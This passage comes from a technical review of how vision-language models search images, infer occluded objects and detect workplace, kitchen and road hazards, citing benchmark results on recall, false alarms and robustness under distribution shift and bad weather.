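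Their own method uses the attention map only as an initial estimate. It then picks a window, prompts the VLM to rate how relevant the contents are to the question, and updates its estimates for nearby windows. A close-up changes the estimates only for a small area around it, because moving a narrow window slightly can leave the target entirely out of view.

To choose the next window, the program adds a bonus for uncertainty to each window's estimated relevance and picks the highest total. For example, if the bonus equals the uncertainty, the workbench, with a relevance of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.1, scores 0.7. An unexamined corner with a relevance of 0.4 and an uncertainty of 0.4 scores 0.8, so the program looks there next even though the workbench has the higher estimated relevance. At the end, the program combines the most relevant regions into one compact image, which the VLM uses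 to answer.

The method needs no extra training, and it helped small open models considerably. On the 8K version of HR-Bench, InternVL3.5-8B improved from 57.0% to 74.6% and Qwen3-VL-8B from 72.8% to 79.5%. The black-crop results show that these older tests are a poor measure of search in large models, but the gains here come from comparing each model with and without the method.

Nearly all of InternVL3.5-8B's gain came from questions about a single object, where its accuracy rose from 60.3% to 90.8%. On questions about several objects, it rose only from 53.8% to 58.5%. Zooming makes each object clearer but can cut out the space between them, which matters for dangers that arise from two objects together, such as the grinder and the solvent.

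### Recognising that something is hidden

Cropping an image can't reveal the part of an object that another object covers. A model has to notice that part of the object is hidden and infer it from what is visible. *Beyond the Visible* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced O-Bench, which tests this ability with 1,365 images and 4,588 questions.

They started with photographs in which the target object was in full view, then used an image generator to create another object and pasted it in. They therefore knew exactly what the pasted object hid, and in some images it hid nothing. They tested 22 models, and three volunteers answered 500 questions each. The best model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025:

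| Task | Guessing | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does this object partly hide that one? | 50% | 84.5% | 97.0% |
| Is this object partly hidden? | 50% | 76.7% | 96.7% |
| Which description fits the complete object? | 25% | 66.3% | 91.3% |
| Questions that rely on the complete object, such as how many tyres a truck has | 25% | 51.1% | 84.0% |
| What share of the object is hidden? | 25% | 32.5% | 79.0% |
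| Average | 35% | 62.2% | 89.6% |

Many models did little better than guessing when asked whether an object was partly hidden. Claude Opus 4, for example, scored 51.4%. Most models tended to answer that the object was complete. When models estimated how much was hidden, they guessed too low more often than too high. A model that treats the visible half of a cylinder as the whole object would give an operator no warning that the rest is hidden.

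Accuracy fell as more of the object was hidden. On average, the 22 models chose the right description 57.3% of the time when less than 20% of the object was hidden and 36.8% of the time when at least 40% was. Random guessing among the four options would give 25%. If the models guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it 43% of the time with light occlusion and 16% with heavy occlusion.

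Part of this drop occurs because heavy occlusion removes evidence that anyone would need to choose the right description. The wrong descriptions differ from the right one mainly in the hidden part. Liu and colleagues don't give separate human scores for light and heavy occlusion, but people scored 91.3% on the task as a whole, so the images usually contained enough evidence.

Turning on reasoning mode raised the average scores of three models slightly, by about five points each. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 54.5% without it, which was still higher than the other two models scored with it.

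### Counting behind a black box

O-Bench gives a score for each level of occlusion, but it doesn't show the same scene with and without the obstacle. *CAPTURE* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison. It uses 924 photographs of objects in regular patterns, such as cans in a grid, with a black box covering part of each pattern. It also includes 1,250 simple drawings of 5 to 15 dots or squares. The models had to count all the objects, assuming that the pattern continued behind the box.

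The error for each image is 100 × |y − ŷ| / (y + ŷ), where y is the true number and ŷ is the model's answer. In one photograph of 20 bread rolls, GPT-4o answered 16, an error of 100 × 4 / 36, or 11%. The table gives the average error, so lower is better:

| Model | Photographs, uncovered | Photographs, partly covered | Drawings, uncovered | Drawings, partly covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
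| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 14.8% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen2-VL | 19.0% | 29.3% | 6.6% | 11.7% |
| Molmo | 25.9% | 32.5% | 8.4% | 17.7% |
| InternVL2 | 26.2% | 32.9% | 16.4% | 17.6% |

On a sample of 100 partly covered photographs, people had an error of 3.8% and GPT-4o had an error of 14.1%. On a sample of 100 partly covered drawings, the errors were 0.9% for people and 8.4% for GPT-4o.

Every model did worse with the box, but on photographs most of the error was already present without it. GPT-4o's error rose by only 1.4 points, but that doesn't show it was good at inferring hidden objects. The average photograph contained 61 objects, and the box hid 14 of them. A system that counted the 47 visible objects perfectly and ignored the rest would have an error of about 13% on such a photograph, slightly less than GPT-4o's average.

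CountGD, a specialised counting program, works in roughly this way. On the 149 photographs it hadn't seen in training, its error rose from 3.2% to 10.3% when the box was there, but it still beat all four VLMs. When Pothiraj and colleagues gave the VLMs CountGD's total as a hint, the VLMs improved but still did worse than CountGD alone.

On the drawings, the models were better at filling in what was missing. A model that ignored the hidden shapes would have an error of roughly 16%, and GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL both had lower errors. The number of hidden shapes affected the error more than the total number of shapes did.

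Pothiraj and colleagues also gave three of the models extra information about the covered photographs. The models' average error fell from 25.7% to 17.3% when the prompt listed the coordinates of the visible objects, and to 10.0% when it listed the hidden ones as well. GPT-4o's error fell from 14.8% to 9.2% and then to 2.9%. The models therefore had trouble both locating visible objects and inferring hidden ones. Using an image generator to fill in the covered area helped much less, partly because the generator sometimes continued the pattern incorrectly.

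### How far has the gap closed?

The best model on VisualNeedle is now close to people at finding visible details. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 56%, seven points below the majority vote of three people, which is a demanding comparison for one model. At least two annotators were right on 63.0% of questions, and exactly one was right on a further 11.7%, so the average score of a single annotator must lie between 46% and 67%. Gemini 3.1 Pro may already match a typical person on this test, although GPT-5.4, released a month later, does not.

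The most recent measured gap for occlusion is much larger, at 27 points on O-Bench. But that result is from 2025, and the models tested in CAPTURE are older still. GPT-4o did no better than guessing at the letter search that was almost trivial for several 2026 models, so its counting errors are a poor guide to current models.

None of the five papers behind these results tests a model released since mid-2026. The public leaderboard for *VisualOverload* lists only the 37 models from the original tests, with o3 in first place. The separate *VisualOverload Leaderboard* for new submissions has one result slightly better than o3's, with 71.1% overall and 21.1% on the hard questions. That result is listed under the name of an older model that scored 53.4% in the original tests, so it is unclear which system produced it.

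The most recent evidence on occlusion comes from the 34 VisualNeedle questions about partly hidden objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 42% of them correctly with crops, compared with 68% of the questions about reading text. The nine models averaged 23%, their lowest score on any of the five types of question. With so few questions, each one changes a model's score by about three points. Chen and colleagues also don't report how well people did on these questions.

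## What goes wrong when a model must find hazards rather than objects?

A model can recognise every object in a workshop and still miss that a gas cylinder is unchained or that a grinder is too close to solvent. In laboratory images, most vision-language models missed hazards that they could identify from a written description. On building sites, in kitchens and on roads, models often raised false alarms.

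### Relations that models fail to read from an image

*Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLMs on LabHazVision, a set of 1,207 synthetic laboratory images. GPT-5 first converted written scenarios into scene graphs, which list the objects in a scene, their states and the relations between them, such as gloves lying on a clean surface. An image generator then drew each scene from its graph. Images counted as hazardous only if they showed a definite violation or accident, such as a chemical spill or missing eye protection, and 37.4% did.

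Each model had to decide whether a scene was hazardous and count the hazards. It received either the image alone or the scene graph alone, as text. The graphs behind this table left out properties such as "flammable", so the models had to infer the danger from states and relations:

| Model | Input | Precision | Recall | F1 | Average error in hazard count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Image | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
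| Qwen3-VL-8B | Text | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | Image | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | Text | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Image | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Text | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.16 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed 53% of the hazardous scenes when given the images, but rarely flagged a safe one. It missed only 5% when given the text. The models evidently had enough information about laboratory safety, but had trouble extracting the relevant facts from the images.

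Precision, recall and F1 here treat a hazardous image as correctly flagged however many of its hazards the model noticed. Counting the hazards is a stricter test, and the models did badly on it. LLaVA-NeXT, the weakest model, never labelled an image as hazardous and had a count error of 0.55. If it answered zero every time, the images contain 0.55 hazards on average, or about 1.5 per hazardous image. Claude's error of 0.39 is therefore not much better than always answering zero.

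The gap between image and text depends on finding the relevant objects and recognizing their state, as well as on reading the relations between them. A scene graph contains only the key objects, so a model given one doesn't have to search the bench or decide which bottles matter. The graph can also give an object's state directly, whereas the image shows only a wet patch.

Gemini 3 Pro had a much smaller gap, with an F1 of 0.86 from images and 0.96 from text. But the team had also used it to filter the test images, keeping only those it classified as matching the scene graph and the list of hazards. This tends to remove images whose hazards Gemini can't detect. In a sample of 394 images that people also checked, Gemini rejected 125 that the people had accepted.

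### Writing out the scene before judging it

If models reason well from a scene graph, they might do better by writing one themselves before they answer. Chakraborty and colleagues first tried this with a prompt. Claude's recall rose from 0.47 to 0.68, but its precision fell from 0.94 to 0.73 and its count error grew from 0.39 to 0.45. Qwen3-VL changed in the same way, while Gemini 3 Pro didn't benefit. Lowering a detector's confidence threshold also raises recall and lowers precision, so some of the gain may come from the models reporting hazards more readily.

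The team then used reinforcement learning to train three small models to write a scene graph before giving a verdict. For each image, the model produced several answers. An answer earned one reward for following this format and another for a correct verdict. Training made the answers with higher rewards more likely.

A second part of the training directed the model's attention to the hazard. Each image came with a mask that marked the relevant region, such as the spill. The software measured how much attention the model gave to each cell of the image while writing its verdict, and calculated

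D = 2 × Σ(m × p) / (Σm + Σp)

where m is 1 for cells inside the marked region and 0 elsewhere, and p is the cell's share of the attention. The penalty is −ln D. Because the shares always add up to 1, the denominator stays the same for a given image, and halving the attention inside the region adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the penalty.

| Model | F1 before training | F1 with rewards only | F1 with rewards and attention | Recall, before and after | Precision, before and after |
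| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.20 → 0.58 | 1.00 → 0.90 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.22 → 0.69 | 1.00 → 0.98 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.27 → 0.51 | 0.96 → 0.96 |

The attention penalty added 0.24 to the smallest model's F1, compared with 0.03 for the larger Qwen model and 0.06 for Gemma. Unlike the prompt, the full training raised recall a great deal with little or no loss of precision, and some of the gain carried over to 21 real photographs.

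It is less clear that writing the scene graph caused the improvement. The reward depended only on the graph's format and the final verdict, so a model could earn the full reward with a wrong graph. The team also didn't train a version to give the verdict directly. Training on 841 images from the same generator might have produced much of the gain without any graph.

### One kind of hazard for the whole scene

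A driver on a busy road faces several hazards at once and has to judge which matters most. *BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open VLMs on this task, using 500 photographs of roads in Bangladesh. The models chose from 11 kinds of hazard, such as people crossing informally or a bus blocking the view, plus a category for scenes with no major hazard.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the category for rickshaws and easybikes (battery-powered three-wheelers) in 426 photographs (85.2%), while the annotators chose it in 205 (41.0%). Qwen's accuracy across all categories was 38.2%, the highest of the three models, but choosing the rickshaw category every time would have scored 41.0%.

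Always giving the same answer scores well on other parts of the test too. The models were right about whether a photograph contained a hazard 88.0% to 89.2% of the time, but 89.0% of the photographs contained one, so always answering "yes" would have done about as well. InternVL3-8B had the best accuracy for severity, at 61.2%, yet it recognised none of the 58 high-severity cases because it rated most hazards as medium. Qwen recognised three, and MiniCPM-V-4.6 recognised 13 but also gave the top rating to many less serious hazards.

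Al Maruf and colleagues suggest that prominent vehicles dominate the models' interpretation of the whole scene. In one of their examples, a pedestrian is in immediate danger, but the models focus on a rickshaw and rate the severity as medium. Another possible explanation is that Qwen relied partly on the prompt, which described the photographs as showing mixed traffic in Bangladesh and listed rickshaws as a category. Running the same prompt with blank images would show how much the wording affected its answers.

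The labels also limit what we can conclude from the low scores. Each photograph has only one correct category, so a model that detected the pedestrian but ranked the rickshaw first scores the same as one that missed the pedestrian. One person labelled each photograph, and two of the four annotators then reviewed the whole set, including their own work. Without independent labels, nobody knows how often people would agree on the main hazard or its severity. Even so, differences of judgement are unlikely to explain a score of zero out of 58.

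### Expected combinations that override what is visible

Some false alarms occur because a scene contains things that could cause an accident. In the laboratory test, adding properties such as "flammable" and "breakable" to the scene graphs lowered Mistral Medium 3's precision from 0.88 to 0.68. Mistral often mistook a flammable liquid in a closed bottle for an accident.

Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, studied this kind of error on building sites. Zhou removed the workers from photographs of sites with an excavator, then pasted the same worker back in either near the machine or far from it. This produced 355 pairs of images that differed only in the worker's position. Zhou asked two open VLMs whether the worker was close enough for the excavator to hit.

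Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported a hazard in 84.5% of the near images and 74.1% of the far ones. InternVL3.5-8B reported a hazard in every image. The false alarms weren't limited to borderline cases. In the quarter of far images where the worker was farthest from the excavator, the distance between them was at least 3.5 times the excavator's apparent size, and Qwen still reported a hazard in 66.3% of those images.

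Zhou compared the models' scores for "hazard" and "safe" before they answered. A positive difference favours "hazard". The averages for the same scenes were:

| Scene | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excavator, no worker | −0.79 | 4.77 |
| Excavator, worker far away | 0.69 | 8.03 |
| Excavator, worker nearby | 1.31 | 9.06 |

Adding a distant worker raised Qwen's score by 1.48, enough to change its typical answer from "safe" to "hazard". Moving that worker into danger added only 0.62. Both models gave the image with the nearer worker a higher score in roughly three-quarters of pairs, so position did matter, but much less than the worker's presence. InternVL raised an alarm when it was shown an excavator and asked about a worker, even when nobody was there.

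On a busy site, a worker and an excavator are often in view together, so a model like this would raise alarms almost constantly. More workers and machines would also create more pairs that could trigger an alarm.

Zhou trained probes on the models' internal signals to test whether the models encode distance. Given a random pair of one near and one far image, Qwen's answer score ranks the two correctly 68% of the time, compared with 82% for the probe. For InternVL, the figures are 63% and 91%. Zhou concludes that the models encode the distance but make too little use of it.

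That conclusion is less certain for real photographs. Zhou also tested Qwen on 140 unedited images, all showing both a worker and an excavator. Qwen flagged 65 of the 70 violations, but also 62 of the 70 safe scenes. The probe, trained on the edited pairs, ranked these photographs correctly only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. The probe may have learned cues specific to a single pasted worker, or the model may not represent the distance well in real scenes with several workers.

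The same doubt applies to Zhou's remedy, which adjusted the model's decision using its internal distance signal. At the same sensitivity to real hazards, this raised the share of safe scenes that Qwen judged safe from 36% to 58%, and did better than changing the threshold.

### Alarms in safe kitchens

*SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng et al., 2026) tested eleven models in simulated kitchens, some with an inserted hazard such as a phone in the sink. In kitchens without an inserted hazard, nearly all the models reported a hazard more than half the time. Some of these reports may have been reasonable, because an ordinary kitchen can contain a sharp knife or a hot pan. The rate at which a model reported hazards in these kitchens is therefore an upper limit on its false alarm rate there.

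The models raised frequent alarms but did not always identify the inserted hazards. A model got credit only if it named the right hazard. Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested on only 100 examples, did so in 52.5% of cases from images alone and in 92.5% when it also received a text description of the visible objects and their states. As in the laboratory test, the written description removed most of the errors.

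The gain varied with the type of hazard. Gemini recognised every fire hazard from the image, probably because a lit stove is easy to see. It recognised only 21.4% of hazards to property, such as the phone in the sink, from the image, but 85.7% with the description. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues suggest that a particular object is hard to pick out in a cluttered sink or microwave. They didn't compare cluttered sinks with empty ones, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

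Models did worse when hazards weren't the subject of the question. In another test, they had to plan a robot's next action during a household task and deal with any hazard first. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right corrective action in 33.1% of cases from images and 60.1% with the description. When models chose the wrong action, they usually continued the household task.

### Early warnings and false alarms on video

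A monitoring system also has to decide when to warn. *PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 481 videos of situations that led to an accident and 259 of situations that didn't. Each model saw a three-second window that moved forward 0.3 seconds at a time, along with a short summary of what had come before. A warning was valid if it came after the danger became visible and at least one second before the accident.

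Gemini 3.1 Pro gave some warning at least a second before the accident in 93.6% of the risky videos. Its first warning was valid in only 30.8%, and was both valid and about the right danger in 20.0%, the best result of the 13 models. Across the models, about 43% of well-timed first warnings were about the wrong danger. In one case, a brown sedan was pulling into the lane, but a model warned about a turquoise bus.

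Models that scored higher on this strict measure also tended to raise more false alarms in safe videos, with a correlation of 0.64. That estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 13 models, and a standard calculation gives a range of about 0.1 to 0.9. This suggests that the models differ partly in how readily they warn, as detectors with different thresholds do.

Repeated checks make false alarms more likely, as do extra harmless objects. But rare errors on single checks can't explain why Claude Opus 4.7 gave an average of 38.9 false warnings per safe driving clip.

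Claude did much better in homes than on roads:

| Setting | Risky videos with a valid first warning | Safe videos with a false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daily life | 56.2% | 22.7% |
| Driving | 6.2% | 81.9% |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models react to activity instead of working out whether it will lead to harm. An infant climbing over a crib rail looks unusual, whereas traffic before a crash looks much like ordinary traffic. The results fit this explanation, but the team didn't test it by varying the amount of activity within a scene. Some driving dangers also leave very little time for a valid warning. In one example, a cyclist is hit 1.5 seconds after a car ahead starts to brake.

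The number of false alarms also depends on how a false alarm is defined. When the start of the danger was unclear, annotators chose a later frame, which can make a sensible early warning count as premature. In the Bangladesh study, by contrast, 80.8% of the photographs were labelled "latent", meaning that a careful driver should prepare for a danger that hasn't yet developed. A model trained for one of these tests could do badly on the other. The false alarms in safe videos are stronger evidence of over-warning, because two annotators checked that those clips contained no hazard requiring action.

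### Different answers to the same scene

A model may find a hazard on one attempt and miss it on the next. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Towards Evaluating Proactive Risk Awareness of Multimodal Language Models* with PaSBench, an earlier set of 128 image sequences and 288 written logs of everyday situations. The models had to point out the risk without the user asking a question. They ran each model on every case 16 times, with settings that allowed its answers to vary.

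Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the risk in 71% of its attempts on images, but found only 55% of the risks every time in 16 attempts. On the written logs, it was right in 64% of attempts and found 45% of the risks every time.

These misses are concentrated in certain risks. The model found just over half of the risks in all 16 attempts, and the rest in about 36% of attempts on average ((0.71 − 0.55) / 0.45). If every risk had an independent 71% chance of detection on each attempt, the model would have found only 0.4% of them all 16 times (0.71^16). A single test run would not distinguish reliable detections from unreliable ones.

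Running a model several times and keeping every risk it reports would recover many of the misses. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, found about 30% of the image risks in a single attempt and 87.5% in at least one of 32 attempts. But PaSBench contains no safe scenes, so it can't measure how many false alarms this method would produce. If each attempt had a 5% chance of a false alarm, 32 independent attempts would produce at least one false alarm in 81% of safe scenes.

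Yuan and colleagues argue that the models have the necessary knowledge but don't apply it consistently. When they gave a model the relevant safety rule and asked whether anything in the scene broke it, the model recognised the violation in 68% to 93% of the cases it had previously missed. Part of this gain comes from a much easier search, because the rule specified what to look for. Every case broke the rule, so a tendency to answer yes would also have helped, although the model had to give the right explanation too.

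The team found no clear drop in performance with longer logs, or with three pictures instead of two. This is weak evidence against an effect of complexity, because the logs ranged only from about 400 to 800 words and each case contained only one target risk.

### Readings that are each below their limits

Hazards can combine even when none of them would justify an alarm alone. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (2026) tested five language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 60 scenarios with sensor readings given as text. The models scored 0.975 to 1.000 at recognising a single reading above its limit. But according to the study's summary, they gave no precautionary warning when several readings were high and each was below its limit.

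The scores varied more than that summary suggests. They ranged from 0 to 0.208 on one question about the combined readings, but reached 0.592 on another. Putting the readings in a table instead of prose didn't consistently improve the scores, so the format probably wasn't the main difficulty.

Whether the models were wrong depends on how the readings combine. For some chemicals, a warning would be justified. US workplace rules for mixtures of airborne contaminants require that the concentrations, each divided by its own limit, add up to no more than 1. Two solvents, each at 60% of its limit, add up to 1.2, so the mixture is over the limit even though each reading passes separately.

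Other readings can't be added in this way. Noise and carbon monoxide, each at 60% of its limit, have no combined limit to exceed. A simultaneous rise in temperature, smoke and carbon monoxide could still justify a warning, because a small fire would raise all three. To identify such a likely common cause, the model would need information about which readings tend to rise together.

A general rule to warn whenever several readings are high would cause many false alarms. Suppose a site has ten sensors, and each reads high but within its limit 10% of the time, independently of the others. At least two would be high 26% of the time. A model that gives no warning might be applying the limits correctly, so a low score shows a failure only in scenarios with a specific reason to expect combined harm.

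The study also used text, so it tests how models reason about combined hazards rather than how well they see them.

### Do crowded scenes make these errors worse?

The most direct hint of a density effect comes from a simulated workshop after an earthquake. In *Autonomous VR-Based Risk Detection for Situational Awareness in Dangerous Settings* (2026), Eskandari, Indukuri and colleagues sent a virtual robot around the room and had GPT-4o look for hazards in about 40 images. They had identified 19 hazards themselves, using US workplace safety standards.

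GPT-4o found 18 of the 19 hazards, for a recall of 94.7%. It missed a cylinder behind another object. It also made four false reports, which put its precision at 81.8%. Two described things that weren't there, such as a container of flammable liquid in a view of an unsecured gas cylinder and a blocked safety shower. The other two misdescribed a real hazard, such as an unsecured cylinder that GPT-4o described as "in a safety zone".

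All five errors occurred where objects were close together, and Eskandari and colleagues infer that denser images will produce more errors. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of the correct reports also came from crowded views, which the paper doesn't give. If half of the views were crowded, five independent errors would all fall in crowded views by chance about 3% of the time. If four-fifths were crowded, as they might be in a damaged workshop, this would happen about 33% of the time.

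The high recall also comes from testing one model from 2024 in one room. Qwen2.5-VL-72B found only six of the 19 hazards with the same images and prompt, so the result doesn't apply to VLMs in general.

None of the eight studies increases the number of visible hazards while keeping the rest of the scene the same. The table shows what each one changed:

| Study | What changed | Evidence about the number of hazards |
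| --- | --- | --- |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Image or text as input | Counts hazards, but doesn't report accuracy for each number |
| Al Maruf and colleagues | Different road scenes | One main hazard labelled per scene |
| Zhou | Worker absent, far away or nearby | Adds an object to a fixed scene, but at most one hazard |
| Torres-Fonseca and colleagues | Hazard inserted or not | Compares scenes with and without a hazard |
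| Zhao and colleagues | Risky or safe video | Compares different videos |
| Yuan and colleagues | Repeated attempts | One target risk per case |
| *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* | One reading above its limit, or several below | Number and level change together |
| Eskandari and colleagues | Views of one room | No controlled change in number |

Zhou's experiment comes closest to testing the effect of several hazards, because it shows that adding one object to an otherwise identical scene can cause a false alarm. A simulator like the one behind SafetyALFRED could test that effect directly. Researchers could place a phone in the sink and record how often a model reports it, then turn on the stove in the same kitchen without changing the view of the sink and record the rate again.

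## How does a change of test setting affect the measured accuracy?

A system that does well in one workshop may score lower in another that is equally crowded. The second workshop may be darker, have fewer unchained cylinders, or follow stricter safety rules. All three are distribution shifts, but each affects the score differently and needs a different remedy.

### Three things that can change

Let X be a photograph and Y its correct label, "hazard" or "safe". P(X) describes how often each kind of photograph occurs, and P(Y | X) is the probability of each label for a given photograph. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey by Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), divides shifts into covariate shift, where P(X) changes but P(Y | X) doesn't, and semantic or concept shift, where P(Y | X) changes.

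If the workshop starts operating at night, its photographs become darker, but an unchained cylinder is still a hazard. This kind of change is called covariate shift. A system loses accuracy only if it relied on something that the darkness hides.

Semantic shift occurs if the first workshop accepts a wheeled cradle as securing a cylinder and the second requires a chain, so that the same photograph is labelled safe in one and hazardous in the other. A system that has learned the first workshop's rule perfectly will misjudge every cylinder held only by a cradle in the second, and better lighting won't help. Tamang and colleagues also count new categories as semantic shift. *Towards a Multi-Agent Vision-Language System for Zero-Shot Novel Hazardous Object Detection* (Shriram, Perisetla and colleagues, 2025) uses 200 road videos of such cases, including animals and debris that standard driving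 datasets don't list as categories.

Hazards can also become more or less common while hazards and safe objects look the same, so that P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) doesn't. If unchained cylinders become rarer, for example, precision falls even when recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same, as in the earlier comparison of scenes with ten hazards and with one.

By Bayes' rule, a change in how often hazards occur also changes P(Y | X). For example, a blurry photograph of a cylinder is less likely to show a hazard where hazards are rare. The survey's definitions would class this as semantic shift, even though what counts as a hazard has not changed. A new confidence threshold may be enough to correct for a change in frequency, but a change in what counts as a hazard requires new labels.

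### When only the mix of scenes changes

Overall recall also depends on how many of the hazards are in crowded scenes. Suppose a system has the following recall, and two tests draw their hazards from different scenes:

| Scene | Recall | Share of hazards, test A | Share of hazards, test B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse | 95% | 70% | 20% |
| Medium | 85% | 20% | 30% |
| Dense | 60% | 10% | 50% |

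In test A, recall is 0.7 × 95 + 0.2 × 85 + 0.1 × 60 = 89.5%. In test B, it is 0.2 × 95 + 0.3 × 85 + 0.5 × 60 = 74.5%. The system is equally good in each kind of scene in both tests, but its overall recall is 15 points lower in test B because a larger share of the scenes are difficult.

The shares must be of hazards, not photographs, because a dense photograph contains more hazards. If a test has 70% sparse, 20% medium and 10% dense photographs, with 1, 3 and 10 hazards in each respectively, the dense photographs contain 43% of the hazards. Recall over all hazards would then be 77%, instead of the 89.5% calculated from shares of photographs.

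Now suppose that test B's site is also dustier, and the dust lowers recall by 5 points in every kind of scene, to 90%, 80% and 55%. Overall recall in test B falls to 69.5%, 20 points below test A. To separate the two effects, the tester can weight the new recall figures by each kind of scene's share in test A. The result is 84.5%, so dust accounts for 5 points of the difference and the mix of scenes for the other 15.

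In general, if w is the share of hazards in each kind of scene and r is the recall there, the difference between the tests is

R_B − R_A = Σ (w_B − w_A) r_A + Σ w_B (r_B − r_A)

The first sum is the effect of the mix, and the second is the loss within each kind of scene. When that loss varies between kinds of scene, the second sum also depends on each kind's share of the test. If dust lowered recall by 10 points in dense scenes and had no effect elsewhere, overall recall would fall by 5 points with test B's shares but only 1 point with test A's. Testers should therefore publish recall for each kind of scene, using categories narrow enough that scenes in the same category are similar at both sites. If "dense" means 20 objects at one site and 60 at the other, part of the mix effect will still look like a loss of robustness.

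### Two differences at once

Suppose recall is 95% in a quiet workshop by day and 48% in a crowded workshop at night. The 47-point drop could come from crowding, darkness, or both. A larger sample from the same two settings wouldn't show which, because crowding and darkness always occur together in the data.

The tester also needs to measure the other two combinations. Suppose recall is 60% in the crowded workshop by day and 76% in the quiet one at night. Crowding alone then lowers recall by 35 points from 95%, and darkness alone lowers it by 19. If the losses added, recall with both would be 95 − 35 − 19 = 41%. If they multiplied, it would be 48%, because darkness cuts recall in the quiet workshop to 80% of its daytime level (76 / 95), and 80% of 60% is 48%. The measured 48% fits the second pattern, in which darkness reduces recall by the same proportion in both workshops. A figure below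 41% would mean that crowding and darkness make each other's effects worse.

### Detectors in bad weather

Corruption tests avoid the problem of a changing mix because a program adds fog, blur or noise to existing photographs, so the objects, their positions and the labels stay the same. The ImageNet-C benchmark established this approach for image classifiers, using graded levels of severity.

*Optimal Sensor Data Fusion Architecture for Object Detection in Adverse Weather Conditions* (2018) reports that accuracy fell by more than 20% when the team added bad weather to images from KITTI, a set of street scenes recorded in good weather. Training on the altered images recovered much of the loss but made one network less accurate in good weather. Michaelis and colleagues also found large losses with the robustness benchmark for detectors that they published in 2019.

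*Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) tested obstacle detectors on 55 frames from a real snowfall, and nearly all the existing methods failed. Adding noise and blur had helped the paper's own method in daylight but made it worse in snow. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), three recent YOLO models and RT-DETR also lost accuracy steadily on COCO as the image corruption became more severe.

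Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, used real weather. They trained five detectors on clear daytime photographs from one driving dataset, BDD100K, and tested them on fog, rain, snow and night photographs from another, ACDC. The table gives AP50 for YOLO11m, the most accurate of the five, and the number of labelled objects per image:

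| Condition | Objects per image | All four classes | Cars | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 13.2 | 68.2% | 83.1% | 63.9% |
| Fog | 5.7 | 68.8% | 82.6% | 57.3% |
| Rain | 5.9 | 51.7% | 78.4% | 48.8% |
| Snow | 6.8 | 51.6% | 83.5% | 57.5% |
| Night | 6.0 | 31.7% | 65.2% | 41.8% |

Overall accuracy didn't fall in fog but fell by more than half at night. The fog images contain fewer than half as many objects as the clear ones, so less crowding may have hidden some of the harm from fog. But the fog and night images contain almost the same number of objects, so crowding can't explain the difference in accuracy between them.

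The overall figures also give each of the four classes equal weight, even if it is rare. The night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks, yet these two classes determine half of the score. The loss at night is 54% averaged over all four classes, but 27% over cars and people alone. In fog, higher scores for trucks and for just 23 buses hid a 10% relative loss for people, so someone who read only the overall score would conclude that fog was harmless.

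Mahin and colleagues also rank the detectors by the share of their clear-weather score that they keep in bad conditions. Faster R-CNN keeps the most, at 80%, compared with 75% for YOLO11m. But YOLO11m is more accurate in bad conditions, averaging 50.9% to Faster R-CNN's 45.0%, because its clear-weather score is higher.

### How much image quality matters to a VLM

How much accuracy a VLM loses depends heavily on the question. In *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026) severely blurred the images in several standard tests. The accuracy of a Qwen2.5-VL-7B model fell from 83.0% to 22.7% on questions about charts, but only from 87.2% to 75.7% on yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present. Chart questions depend on small text, whereas a large object may remain recognisable when blurred. Guessing would score about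 50% on the yes-or-no questions, which also limits how far that score can fall.

On a test of objects and their relations, training the model to restore masked or noisy visual tokens raised its accuracy on blurred images by 6.8 points, from 51.1% to 57.9%. Accuracy on clean images also rose by 4.4 points, so only 2.4 points of the gain on blurred images came from greater robustness. After this training, the model still scored only 24.6% on blurred charts.

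*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models of up to 10 billion parameters on images with simulated glare, fog, motion blur and a dirty lens. Accuracy hardly changed on questions from the French driving theory test. For example, Qwen3.5-9B scored 55.8% on clean images and between 53.8% and 56.4% on degraded ones.

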